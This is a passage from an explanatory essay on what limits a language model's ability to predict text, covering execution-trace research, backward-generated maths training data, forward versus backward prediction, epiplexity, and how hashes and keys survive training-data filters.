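A log is a record that software writes as it runs, such as these two lines:

```
2026-03-14 09:12:07 job 4471 started
2026-03-14 09:12:31 job 4471 finished: 1204 rows in 24 s
```

A predictor can copy the job number and get "24 s" by subtracting one time from the other. But the finishing time depends on how busy the machine was, and the number of rows depends on a file that isn't in the log. The program's source code wouldn't help much, because the code only reads the clock and the file.

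Even a short program with no input can have unpredictable output. If a Python program prints a set of three words, the order of the words can change from one run to the next. There are six possible orders, so the entropy floor can be as high as 2.6 bits.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models predict what code does. It excludes functions that import other software, use randomness, depend on the order of a set or ask for input, so the remaining outputs should all follow from the visible code.

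### Steps matter more than lines

Changing the 5 in the loop to 5,000,000 adds six characters to the program and makes it run a million times as many steps. Real software also runs the same lines repeatedly. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) tests models with questions about software projects. For the median question, the program executes nearly 4,000 lines, but only 192 of them are distinct.

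A model does the same computation per token for either version of the loop, so a long enough run creates an evaluation barrier unless there is a shortcut. This loop has a shortcut because its values repeat every six steps. After 26, x becomes 677, 330, 901, 802, 205 and then 26 again. Anyone who notices this after eleven steps can work out that x is 901 after 5,000,000 steps. The difficulty depends on the number of steps in the quickest method, which may be far fewer than the program takes. Nobody knows a shortcut for Marcus's 500 SHA-1 hashes in sequence.

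A predictor with limited computation cannot run every program to completion, because whatever the limit, some programs take longer. Complexity theory shows that for some of these programs, no other method gives the output much faster. It is also impossible for any program to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

These results are about all possible programs, and models can do much better on the ones people write. Meta's *CWM* (2025) describes a language model trained on records of program runs and tests it on 230 small Python programs, half of which can run forever. The model had to say whether each program always stops and, if not, give an input that makes it run forever. It was right 94% of the time when it reasoned in writing and 37% when it answered directly. Always answering that the program stops would score 50%. *CWM* cautions that the result may not carry over to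 large, complex software.

### Early experiments and the scratchpad

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network with about 2.5 million parameters to predict the output of short Python programs. The network read each program once, character by character, so they used only programs that can be evaluated in a single pass. They excluded nested loops and limited each loop to 16 repetitions in programs with four-digit numbers.

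One test program started with 1,079 and added 4,729 ten times. The correct output is 48,369, and the network with the best training method gave 48,009. As in multiplication, the middle digits were harder than the first and last. Zaremba and Sutskever measured accuracy with teacher forcing, so their accuracy figures are closer to a measure of loss than of how often the network could produce a whole output by itself.

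Training on easy programs first and gradually moving to hard ones sometimes worked worse than using hard programs from the start. The best method gradually raised the difficulty but also included some programs of every difficulty throughout.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that language models were bad at running programs partly because they had to do it in one forward pass. They trained a 137-billion-parameter model to write a *trace* into a "scratchpad" before giving the output. A trace lists each line of code as the program executes it, with the values of the variables. A trace of the loop above would include 10, 101, 202 and 805, so the model would have to do only one squaring at a time.

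On simple programs that the researchers had generated automatically, the fine-tuned model gave the right output 41.5% of the time with traces and 20% without them. They also tested it on programs written by people, counting a program as solved only if the model was right for all three test inputs:

| Training data | Output predicted directly | Output predicted with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 374 programs | 10.3% | 5.1% |
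| About 17,000 more programs, written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| Further traces and single lines of code | not tested | 26.6% |

With few examples, the traces made the results worse. Adding more programs more than tripled the score with traces but halved it without them. More pages of code and output alone may therefore do little to teach a model to run programs.

In a separate experiment on addition, Nye and colleagues trained models to write the steps, then to answer directly. This first stage gave no significant benefit. Deng and colleagues later succeeded with multiplication by removing the steps gradually.

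### CRUXEval in both directions

Gu and colleagues had a language model write many Python functions with inputs, then ran the functions to get the outputs. They kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines that they thought a good programmer could work through in about a minute without taking notes. In *output prediction*, a model gets the function and its input and must give the output. In *input prediction*, it gets the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output.

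One function removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e". The input "xxxxaaee" doesn't end in "a", so the function removes only the two "e"s and returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 wrongly predicted "xxxx". When asked for an input that gives "xxxxaa", it answered "xxxxaae". This differs from the original input but is also correct, as is any input with more "e"s at the end. Gu and colleagues therefore ran the function on each answer and accepted any that produced the right output.

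Log loss is stricter because it measures only the probability assigned to the input on the page. Even a predictor that knew every valid input would have to guess how many "e"s the author typed.

| Model and method | Output prediction | Input prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4, writing steps | 82% | 75% |
| Best open model, answering directly | 44% | 47% |

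Writing out the steps helped more with predicting outputs than with predicting inputs, probably because a model can work through a function line by line but has no similar procedure for finding an input. Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Code Llama 34B, on nearly 140,000 similar examples without steps. Although half of these used functions from the test itself with different inputs, the model's accuracy levelled off below 70% on both tasks.

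### Training on execution traces

Meta's developers produced traces on a much larger scale for their Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. They collected Python functions from online sources, generated inputs for them, and recorded the local variables as each line ran. They traced more than 120 million functions this way, along with 70,000 solutions to programming contests and tests from real software projects. Given the source code and a starting point, the model had to predict which line would run next and what the local variables would then contain. The traces left out global variables and effects outside the program, so they wouldn't help much with the unpredictable parts of a log.

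To measure the effect of the traces, the developers compared smaller models with 8 billion parameters. Adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but accuracy on input prediction rose only from 45.8% to 51.5%. The traces show programs running forwards, which may explain the difference. Scores on a standard test of fixing bugs in real software stayed at about 18%.

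This comparison suggests that ordinary text about code is hard to learn from partly because it leaves out the intermediate states. Developers can supply these states by running the code again and recording them. The same approach wouldn't produce a trace from a hash to its plaintext, because nobody has a practical program that works in that direction.

Training on traces didn't remove the need for written steps, however. The full-size model's accuracy on output prediction was 67% when it answered directly, 88% when it wrote a full trace, and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The traces averaged 497 tokens and the ordinary-language reasoning averaged 1,164.

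Several projects extended this approach. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes next-token prediction as a sparse signal for what programs do, because a model can learn from a line such as `x = foo(y)` how code looks but not which values `x` can take. It therefore adds 15 to 25 print statements to each file to record variables, loops and branches, then runs the file. It discards about three-quarters of the files because their traces are empty or inconsistent. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) also inserts print statements, and has models predict the printed output before giving the final answer.

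*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) converts traces into about 80 million explanations in ordinary language. It trains models on these explanations, then uses reinforcement learning to train them to predict outputs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict a program's state after a command such as running to a chosen line, so one prediction can cover many steps.

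### Current models on longer runs

Models that reason in writing have nearly solved CRUXEval's output task, but researchers still use both the output and input tasks to track the training of small models, as in *More* (2026). *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that CRUXEval's problems make models look better than they are. On the paper's own problems, models predicted outputs correctly 54% of the time and inputs 47% of the time. Output accuracy fell from 72% on the least complex problems to 36% on the most complex.

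In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 400 cases, mostly drawn from solutions to programming contests. Each case pairs one program with two inputs, one of which makes it run longer. Without using tools or running code, the models had to predict both outputs and the values of several variables during and after a loop in the longer run.

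| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
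| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The chance of an error grows with the length of the run, as it does with long base64 strings. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,002 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. *DuET* (2026), which uses language models to predict the results of software tests, finds that simulated execution works well up to about 100 steps and then gets worse.

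However, Chen and colleagues warn that the number of steps isn't the only cause of the gap between shorter and longer runs, because changing the input can also change the program's path, the size of the numbers and the length of the answer. Within each kind of task, they found no clear link between the number of steps and errors. Shortcuts may be one reason. In one case, a loop runs 1,002 times on an input that repeats "01", and the correct output is 251,502. A model could get this answer without following every step by noticing that the total after n repetitions of "01" is n(n + 1), which gives 501 × 502.

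The models did far worse on a routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 predictions right, and every other model and setting got none. Results from one routine are weak evidence about library code in general.

The settings with little or no reasoning are closest to training, and in those settings the models failed on most of the shorter runs too. But the test counts only exact answers. As with multiplication, a model can lower its log loss with partial knowledge, such as the format of an output or the parts that don't depend on the loop.

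## Inverse problems that a model can learn

A calculus teacher can write an integration exercise by starting with the answer and differentiating it. For example, standard rules give 2x sin x + x<sup>2</sup> cos x as the derivative of x<sup>2</sup> sin x. Students then have to integrate that expression, using methods that don't always work. A worksheet that prints the exercise before the answer is in output-first order, like a hash followed by its plaintext, but models can learn to predict answers of this kind.

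### Learning to integrate from derivatives

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) made training data for integration with a method they call *backward generation*. Their program drew a random function f, computed its derivative f′, and saved the pair. They trained a transformer on 40 million such pairs to write f when given f′. Differentiation always works and is fast even for long expressions, whereas the Risch algorithm, which modern integration software relies on, takes more than 100 pages to describe in full.

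Here is one of the problems their model solved:

$$\int \frac{16x^3 - 42x^2 + 2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8 + 112x^7 - 204x^6 + 28x^5 - x^4 + 1}}\,dx$$

The answer is arcsin u, where u = 4x<sup>4</sup> − 14x<sup>3</sup> + x<sup>2</sup>. Checking it is routine. The derivative of arcsin u is u′ divided by the square root of 1 − u<sup>2</sup>, and multiplying out u<sup>2</sup> gives the long polynomial. Someone who has only the problem could work back like this:

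1. Guess from the square root in the denominator that the answer is an arcsine of some u.
2. The numerator must then be u′. Integrate it term by term, so that 16x<sup>3</sup> becomes 4x<sup>4</sup> and so on.
3. Square the resulting u and check that 1 − u<sup>2</sup> matches the polynomial under the root.

The commercial mathematics programs Mathematica and Matlab didn't find the answer, but Mathematica did once the researchers rewrote the polynomial as 1 − u<sup>2</sup>. The difficulty was therefore recognizing the pattern, which a network can learn from examples.

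Lample and Charton compared their model with such programs on 500 problems of each type. A differential equation relates an unknown function to its derivatives, and a second-order one also involves the derivative of the derivative. "Best of 50" means at least one of the model's 50 candidate answers was correct.

| Solver | Integrals | First-order differential equations | Second-order differential equations |
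|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one answer | 98.4% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Model, best of 50 | 99.6% | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| Mathematica, 30 seconds | 84.0% | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Maple | 67.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Matlab | 65.2% | not tested | not tested |

All the integrals came from backward generation, so the test favoured the model. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) reports that, on a different test, Mathematica scored 98.30% and a combination of eight trained models scored 99.79%. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) also points out that Lample and Charton counted both timeouts and wrong answers as failures, although only the transformer should give wrong answers. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) objects that the training and test expressions were far too similar.

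Another critic, Ernest Davis, compared the model to "the worst possible student in a calculus class" (quoted in *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations*, 2020). He meant that it could handle the symbols only because it had been trained on so many examples, without understanding the concepts. That may be true, but log loss doesn't depend on how a predictor reaches its probabilities.

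Lample and Charton accepted any correct answer, as CRUXEval does for inputs, so their scores don't measure how well the model would predict the particular answer on a page. For one differential equation, the model's ten most likely answers were all correct and all written differently.

### Lyapunov functions

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) applied backward generation to finding *Lyapunov functions*, which nobody knows how to do in general. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so we know without calculating its path that if it starts near the bottom, it stays near the bottom. A Lyapunov function plays the same role as energy for other systems that change over time. It is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. Lyapunov proved in 1892 that any system with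 such a function is stable, but he gave no general method of finding one.

It is much easier to start with the function. Take V = x<sup>2</sup> + 2y<sup>2</sup>. V increases fastest in the direction (2x, 4y), so a system that always moves in the opposite direction lowers V. Movement at right angles to (2x, 4y) doesn't change V, so a program can add as much of it as it likes, for example (−4xy, 2x<sup>2</sup>). The sum is

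$$\dot{x} = -2x - 4xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -4y + 2x^2$$

where the dots mean rates of change. V then changes at the rate −4x<sup>2</sup> − 16y<sup>2</sup>, which is never positive.

A solver given only the two equations could try V = ax<sup>2</sup> + by<sup>2</sup>, whose rate of change includes the term (4b − 8a)x<sup>2</sup>y. This term would make V increase somewhere unless b = 2a, so the solver arrives at x<sup>2</sup> + 2y<sup>2</sup> or a multiple of it. In larger systems the right form for V is much harder to guess.

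The training problems must not reveal their answers. Alfarano and colleagues illustrate this with the polynomial 2(X<sup>2</sup> + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7). A model trained on polynomials in this form could copy the roots 3, 5 and 7, but if the program multiplies out the factors, the model has to calculate them. The researchers therefore simplified their equations to remove traces of how they had built them.

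One model was trained on a million backward-generated polynomial systems, and another on the same systems plus 300 that an existing algorithm had solved. The table gives the percentage of systems for which at least one of 50 guesses passed an automatic check. A barrier function is similar to a Lyapunov function but weaker, in that it can also be zero away from the resting point.

| Test systems | Backward examples only | With 300 solved examples |
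|---|---|---|
| Backward-generated | 100% | 99% |
| Random, with a Lyapunov function found by the algorithm | 73% | 83% |
| Random, with a barrier function found by the algorithm | 35% | 89% |

If the model had only learned to undo the steps of the generating program, it should have scored close to zero on the random systems, so 73% is good evidence that it learned something more general.

The researchers also tried new random systems that nobody had solved, after removing some that were obviously unstable.

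| New random systems | Best existing tool | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 3.5% | 12.7% |

Nobody knows how many of these systems have a Lyapunov function, so a perfect solver might not score much higher. Several of the existing tools were also designed for a somewhat different problem. On the smallest polynomial systems, a model trained on barrier functions from the existing algorithm did almost as well, scoring 11.7%. Backward generation matters more for non-polynomial systems, where no algorithm can produce solved examples.

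Twenty-five first-year master's students in mathematics each had 30 minutes to solve three polynomial systems, and they solved 9% overall. The model with 300 solved examples scored 84% on systems from the same set. Neither the generating program nor the people who wrote it had to find a Lyapunov function for any system in the backward-generated data. The model therefore learned a skill that the makers of its data didn't use, which is clearer here than with base64 or arithmetic, although this model trained only on this task.

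### Which problems backward generation leaves out

Generating problems from their answers also determines which problems a model trains on. Lample and Charton drew random functions as answers, averaging 21 tokens, and differentiated them to get problems averaging 70. When they instead drew random problems and kept those that an existing program could integrate, the problems averaged 19 tokens and the answers 50. A model trained only on the first set solved 99.7% of new problems generated the same way, but only 27.5% of those generated the second way, even with 50 attempts. It failed on simple functions such as x<sup>5</sup> sin x, whose integral is a long sum that a random generator would almost never draw.

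Adding the other kind of problem to the training data raised the score from 27.5% to 94.3%. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* questions whether this fixes the overfitting or just teaches the model both sets of patterns.

*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) proves that some bias in the training data is unavoidable for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If NP differs from coNP, a common assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, any efficient program that generates instances of an NP-hard problem with correct answers will never produce some instances. The instances it can produce form a strictly easier problem. The result is about the available data, so it doesn't limit what a network could learn from better data.

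Textbooks probably have the same bias, since their writers often start from a neat answer. A model with a low loss on textbook solutions could therefore still fail on an integral that comes up in an engineer's work.

### Answers and summaries that come first

Ordinary writing often puts the output first too. Newspapers print the headline above the story, scientific papers open with an abstract, and some quiz books give an answer and ask for the question. The writer usually had the source, or knew what happened, before writing the summary.

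Suppose the headline of a football report gives the score as 3–2, and the report then describes the goals in order. The two teams' goals can come in ten possible orders, so if these are equally likely, a predictor's loss on the order is 3.3 bits. If the headline adds that the winners came back from 2–0 down, only one order is possible. A predictor has to work out that order to bring its loss to zero, while the reporter knew it from watching the match.

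The headline still doesn't determine who scored, or when. A model could write a convincing report with invented scorers, but however capable it was, it couldn't work out from the headline who actually scored. An abstract likewise constrains a paper's results without determining every number in its tables. Such text can teach a model to write toward a given outcome, but not to recover details of the source that the summary doesn't determine.

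Detective novels can come closer to determining the answer. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that reveals the criminal's name at the end. To predict the name, the reader has to work it out from the clues, but the novelist may have chosen the murderer before inventing the clues.

In his reply to titotal, Tom Shlomi claimed that a good enough model trained on chess games that name the winner first could play at a superhuman level if prompted with a win for its own side. This is doubtful for games between people. Players often win because their opponents blunder, so an accurate model would predict blunders too.

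He also claimed that if training texts gave the output of a circuit of logic gates before its input, a good enough predictor would be an *NP oracle*, a device that solves any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, a circuit can check whether a filled-in grid solves a given Sudoku puzzle. If a text gives the circuit, then the output "correct", then the grid, the predictor has to solve the puzzle to predict the grid.

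Shlomi thought a future GPT would almost certainly not get this far, because of the limits of training and feasible architectures rather than the loss function. If one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can do it. The training texts would also have to be chosen carefully, because if a program fed random grids to the circuit, the output would almost always be "incorrect" and the model would get no practice at solving puzzles. Somebody would have to make puzzles from correct grids instead, which is backward generation and carries the same risk of bias.

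### Predicting a text forwards and backwards

In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) tested whether the direction of prediction matters in natural language. They trained pairs of models that were identical except that one predicted the next token and the other the previous token. The entropy floor is the same in both directions. The table shows how much higher the backward model's loss was.

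| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

For the largest models in the table, the difference is about 0.03 bits per token in English and 0.11 in French. Backward prediction was also harder in German, Turkish, Finnish, Vietnamese, Greek and Indonesian, by 0.9% to 2.4% for medium-sized models. The gap grew when the models could use more of the surrounding text. Retraining the tokenizer on reversed text didn't change the gap, so the tokenizer wasn't the cause.

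Papadopoulos and colleagues explain the gap partly by *sparsity*, meaning that each output depends on only a few inputs. Suppose four bits x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>4</sub> determine four others:

$$y_1 = x_1, \quad y_2 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad y_3 = x_2 \oplus x_3, \quad y_4 = x_3 \oplus x_4$$

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or. Each y depends on at most two of the x's, but to recover x<sub>4</sub>, a predictor has to combine all four y's. Gradient descent learns such combinations much more easily when they involve few bits. The researchers suggest that languages evolve to be simple in the forward direction because people couldn't otherwise teach them to each other. Their experiments on artificial languages fit this account but can't show that real languages evolved this way.

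The other part of the explanation is that some functions are hard to invert. To illustrate this, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product. Losses are in bits, and the entropy floor is 25.4 bits per line.

| Order | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 32.0 |
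| Product first | 0.03 | 12.1 | 31.1 | 43.3 |

When the product came first, the model gained less than 1 bit of information from it about the larger prime. Once the model had that prime, it found the other one almost perfectly by division. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the hardness of factoring, but a program can factor numbers this small in an instant by trying all 9,592 primes below 100,000. The experiment therefore shows only that the model didn't learn to factor them in training.

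The natural-language gap is small, and it doesn't measure the effect of headlines or abstracts, because reversing the tokens also reverses the grammar of every sentence. The result does suggest that, on average, text is easier for a model to learn in its usual order.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues measure both how much a limited predictor loses and how much it has to learn. For a dataset X, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

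$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The expected log loss of the chosen program is the *time-bounded entropy* of the data. The length of the program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a predictor with this time limit can usefully extract. A list of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every flip a probability of one half. The output of a pseudorandom generator looks the same to an efficient predictor.

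Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers estimate these quantities by training networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This estimate is zero if the loss never falls, and a million bits if the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens.

One experiment used rule 30, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe that repeated application of the rule is hard to reverse, although cryptographers don't use it. Given the starting row, a transformer could predict the row eight steps later with a loss at the entropy floor. When it predicted the starting row from the later row, its loss stayed above the floor.

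The researchers then trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, with the final position placed either after or before the moves. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but predicting the moves from the position requires some idea of how the game could have reached it. With enough computation, the position-first order had higher loss and higher epiplexity. With little computation, the two orders gave similar results, probably because the models learned only surface patterns. After further training, the position-first model was better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

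### Structure that the generating program doesn't contain

In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a program applied four steps of rule 30 to 32 random cells, then hid the first few starting cells. The model received the visible cells and had to predict the final row. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually fell to h bits, which is the entropy floor. To reach it, the model had to infer the hidden cells from the earlier part of the final row, which the generating program didn't need to do because it had all the cells from the start. The computation needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model tried all 2<sup>h</sup> possibilities and eliminated those that didn't fit. Epiplexity also rose with h, as long as h was small enough for the model to learn to infer the hidden cells.

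In a second version, a model could infer the missing information by counting instead of searching. The program drew a random table giving the probability that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others. It printed the table with the entries for some symbols missing, followed by 512 symbols drawn from the full table. The program never had to estimate anything from the sequence, but a good predictor uses the visible entries and estimates the missing ones by counting which symbols have followed which so far. The trained models' losses matched those of this combined strategy, and epiplexity was higher than when the table was fully visible or fully missing.

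A predictor with limited computation may also have to learn shortcuts. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule applied to a grid of cells produces small moving patterns called gliders. Someone without time to apply the rule thousands of times can still make useful predictions by learning how gliders move and collide. Finzi and colleagues tested a similar one-dimensional system, rule 54. With limited computation, models that predicted the final row directly did better and had high epiplexity. With more computation, a model that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better with a much simpler program, probably because it had learned the rule itself.

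They think there is probably no fixed limit on how much more structure a predictor can need than the generating program contains, but they haven't proved it. Their generating programs were very simple, so a model that learned more structure than the programs contained hadn't necessarily learned anything beyond human ability.

### What separates these inverses from hashes

Anyone can check an integral by differentiating it and a plaintext by hashing it, so ease of checking doesn't explain the difference.

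When a model can learn an inverse problem, the problem contains recognizable traces of the answer. In the arcsine example, a model can get the term 4x<sup>4</sup> from 16x<sup>3</sup> without understanding the rest, and the square root suggests which function comes first. As with base64, learning any one of these patterns lowers the loss. After four steps of rule 30, each final cell depends on only nine starting cells, which helps a model work out a few hidden ones. Nobody has found such a trace of the plaintext in a full SHA-256 hash.

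A feasible method for solving the problem must also exist. The search that works for a few hidden cells in the rule 30 experiment would be infeasible for 128. Even when a feasible method exists, training may not find it, as with the five-digit primes.

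## How common such text is

Training data certainly contains hashes, keys and base64, but the best-known audit doesn't measure how much. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten training datasets, including C4 and the Pile, which mixes web pages, books, code and other sources. They counted duplicates, email addresses and phone numbers, among other things, but not hashes, ciphertext, random keys or base64. They also didn't count pages that print an input together with its output.

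Hashes would be fairly easy to count, since few other things consist of exactly 40 or 64 hexadecimal digits. Counting only the hashes that appear near their input would be harder. A program could hash every line and quoted phrase on a page and look for a match, but it would miss any input formatted differently on the page than when it was hashed. Without such a count, the evidence comes from narrower counts and from the rules developers use to clean their data.

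### The counts that exist

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports that Truffle Security, a company that specializes in finding exposed passwords and keys, found about 12,000 that still worked in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The technology news site The Stack gives the archive's compressed size as 400 terabytes. Even at 100 characters each, the keys would take up only 1.2 megabytes. This is a vendor's count, and it leaves out expired keys and every kind of hash, so it is very limited evidence of how common random strings are in general.

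Code probably has a higher rate. For *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), a report on an open model for writing code, paid annotators went through 12,000 excerpts of about 50 lines each. They marked 308 keys and 598 passwords, or about one key or password for every 13 excerpts. The true rate is lower, because software had picked 7,100 of the excerpts that seemed to contain keys or other personal data.

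Better figures exist for text that gives both a problem and its computed answer. Elazar and colleagues noticed that nearly 1% of the Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long. These documents come from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated questions and answers in arithmetic, algebra and other topics, and had been cut off at that length. Since the average document in the Pile is about 6,500 characters long, these documents make up slightly more than 1% of its text.

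*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the 913 billion tokens available to the largest StarCoder 2 model. Notebooks, which alternate explanations, code and the code's output, supply 14.7 billion tokens, or 1.6%, and the outputs are only part of that. Another 6 billion tokens, or 0.7%, pair a program's source code with a compiler's translation of it into a lower-level language. In half of these pairs, the developers deliberately put the output (the translation) first, so the model has to predict the source code from it.

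### What cleaning removes

StarCoder2's developers wrote a rule specifically for encoded data. It searches each code file for three patterns:

- at least 64 characters in a row from the base64 alphabet
- at least eight two-digit hexadecimal numbers in a row
- at least eight Unicode escape codes in a row (a way of writing characters as hexadecimal numbers)

The rule removes a file if any match is longer than 1,024 characters, or if the matches make up more than half of the file. Its description gives no separate figure for how much it removed. For 32 popular languages, all the filtering and sampling together reduced the code from 6,457 gigabytes to 1,923. But about half of that reduction was in HTML, where another rule drops pages with little visible text, so the total can't be used to estimate the amount of encoded data.

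The first StarCoder project used filters that removed about 98% of the JSON by volume and 90% of the YAML, two data formats that programs use for settings and records. The developers then reduced each to the equivalent of one gigabyte so that the model would learn the format without using computation to memorize the contents. These formats hold many random keys and hashes, but also plenty of ordinary data.

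More general rules about the mix of characters often miss hashes. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how training examples affect a model, drops documents in which less than 85% of the characters are letters or digits. A hash consists entirely of letters and digits, so it passes. StarCoder2 drops most code files in which less than 25% of the characters are letters. Six of the sixteen hexadecimal digits are letters, so a file of only hashes would be about 37% letters and would pass. Requiring 50% letters, as StarCoder did for JSON, would catch the hashes but not base64, where 52 of the 64 main characters are letters.

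*OpenCoder* (2024), which describes another open model for code, therefore has two rules that are more direct. One drops files in which more than 40% of the characters are hexadecimal. The other drops files in which long unbroken sequences inside quotation marks make up too much of the text. The developers describe these sequences as often meaningless content such as base64 or hashes.

The same developers also used a language model to measure the loss on a sample of the remaining files, and inspected the files with the highest and lowest loss. They took extremely high loss as a sign that a file might have no patterns to learn, and used what they found to adjust their rules. This is a sensible way to find hashes, but high loss can also mean that the text is too hard for the model measuring it, and a better model might learn from it. Removing everything with high loss would therefore also remove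 much of the text on which Yudkowsky's argument depends.

Other projects judge quality more broadly. *Dolma* (2024), an open training dataset, excludes code files that are mostly numbers or other data. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes using a language model to score code files, giving lower scores to those with a lot of hard-coded data. Language filters have a similar effect on other text. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues used one to keep only English discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub. Such a filter would probably remove a page of nothing but hashes and keep an English bug report that contains two.

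Removing duplicates cuts far more text than any of these rules. OpenCoder's developers started with 486 million Python files and kept 30 million after removing copies and near-copies. Random strings can interfere with this step, because a program that looks for exact copies will keep two pages that differ only in one hash. Elazar and colleagues found that C4 has no exact duplicates but has many pages from a phone-lookup site that differ mainly in the phone number. The StarCoder projects handled this by comparing short overlapping sequences of words and keeping one file from each group that shared most of them.

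### What survives

Most of these rules keep or remove a whole file, so a random string stays in the data if enough ordinary text surrounds it. Under StarCoder2's rule, a 40-digit commit identifier is too short to match the base64 pattern. A 64-digit SHA-256 hash matches it but is far below the 1,024-character limit.

README files, which introduce a software project to its users, often include the hash of a download so that people can check the downloaded file. StarCoder2's training data excludes most plain text files but includes those named "readme", as well as a large amount of documentation in other formats.

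A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a hash for each. JavaScript projects commonly use SHA-512 hashes in base64, which are 88 characters long and each add 512 bits to the loss under uniform guessing. StarCoder2 removes JSON and YAML files with more than 512 lines, which excludes many lock files. It also keeps only a tenth of the JSON and YAML files with words such as "lock" in their names when they appear in proposed changes to a project's code. The remaining lock files often list the same popular packages, so a model may be able to memorize some of the hashes.

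StarCoder's "hash messages" filter removes commits whose messages average too many characters per word, apparently more than 20. When someone undoes a change, Git suggests the message "This reverts commit" followed by the commit's 40-digit identifier. This message averages about 15 characters per word, so it would pass the filter.

People paste logs into forum posts and bug reports. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues removed comments by bots, which tended to contain long logs, and shortened other long comments to 100 lines by cutting the middle. They also used a second model to find and remove keys and passwords. In tests, it found 81% of the keys, so some would have remained.

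Cleaning can also change why a token is unpredictable. If a 300-line comment gives a program's input at line 150 and its output at the end, cutting the middle removes the input and keeps the output. A model could have computed the output from the original comment, but the shortened comment no longer determines it. Removing a secret key from a tutorial can likewise leave behind a message encrypted with that key.

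### Share of tokens and share of loss

A hash can take up a different share of the loss than of the text, because a random digit costs more than a typical letter of prose. To compare them, it helps to measure loss per byte instead of per token, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) does for models that split text differently:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens} \times \text{average loss per token in bits}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

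In plain English text, one character is one byte. *Llamazip* (2025), which uses Meta's Llama 3 to compress text, reports an average of 2.07 bits per character on three documents that appeared after the model's release. It also cites 0.84 bits per character for an earlier program, LLMZip, on a document that was probably not in its model's training data. These figures give a plausible range for loss, although today's best models probably have a lower loss than Llama 3. They don't show that the earlier program was better, because they come from different documents.

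A new commit identifier takes 160 bits to encode. That is equivalent to about 77 characters of prose (13 words) at 2.07 bits per character, or about 190 characters (32 words) at 0.84.

Suppose that some share of a dataset's tokens comes from new hexadecimal hashes and the rest from prose. The shares in the table's first column are assumed, not measured. The calculation also assumes that a token covers two digits of a hash or four characters of prose. A hash token then takes 8 bits to encode, and a prose token takes 8.3 or 3.4.

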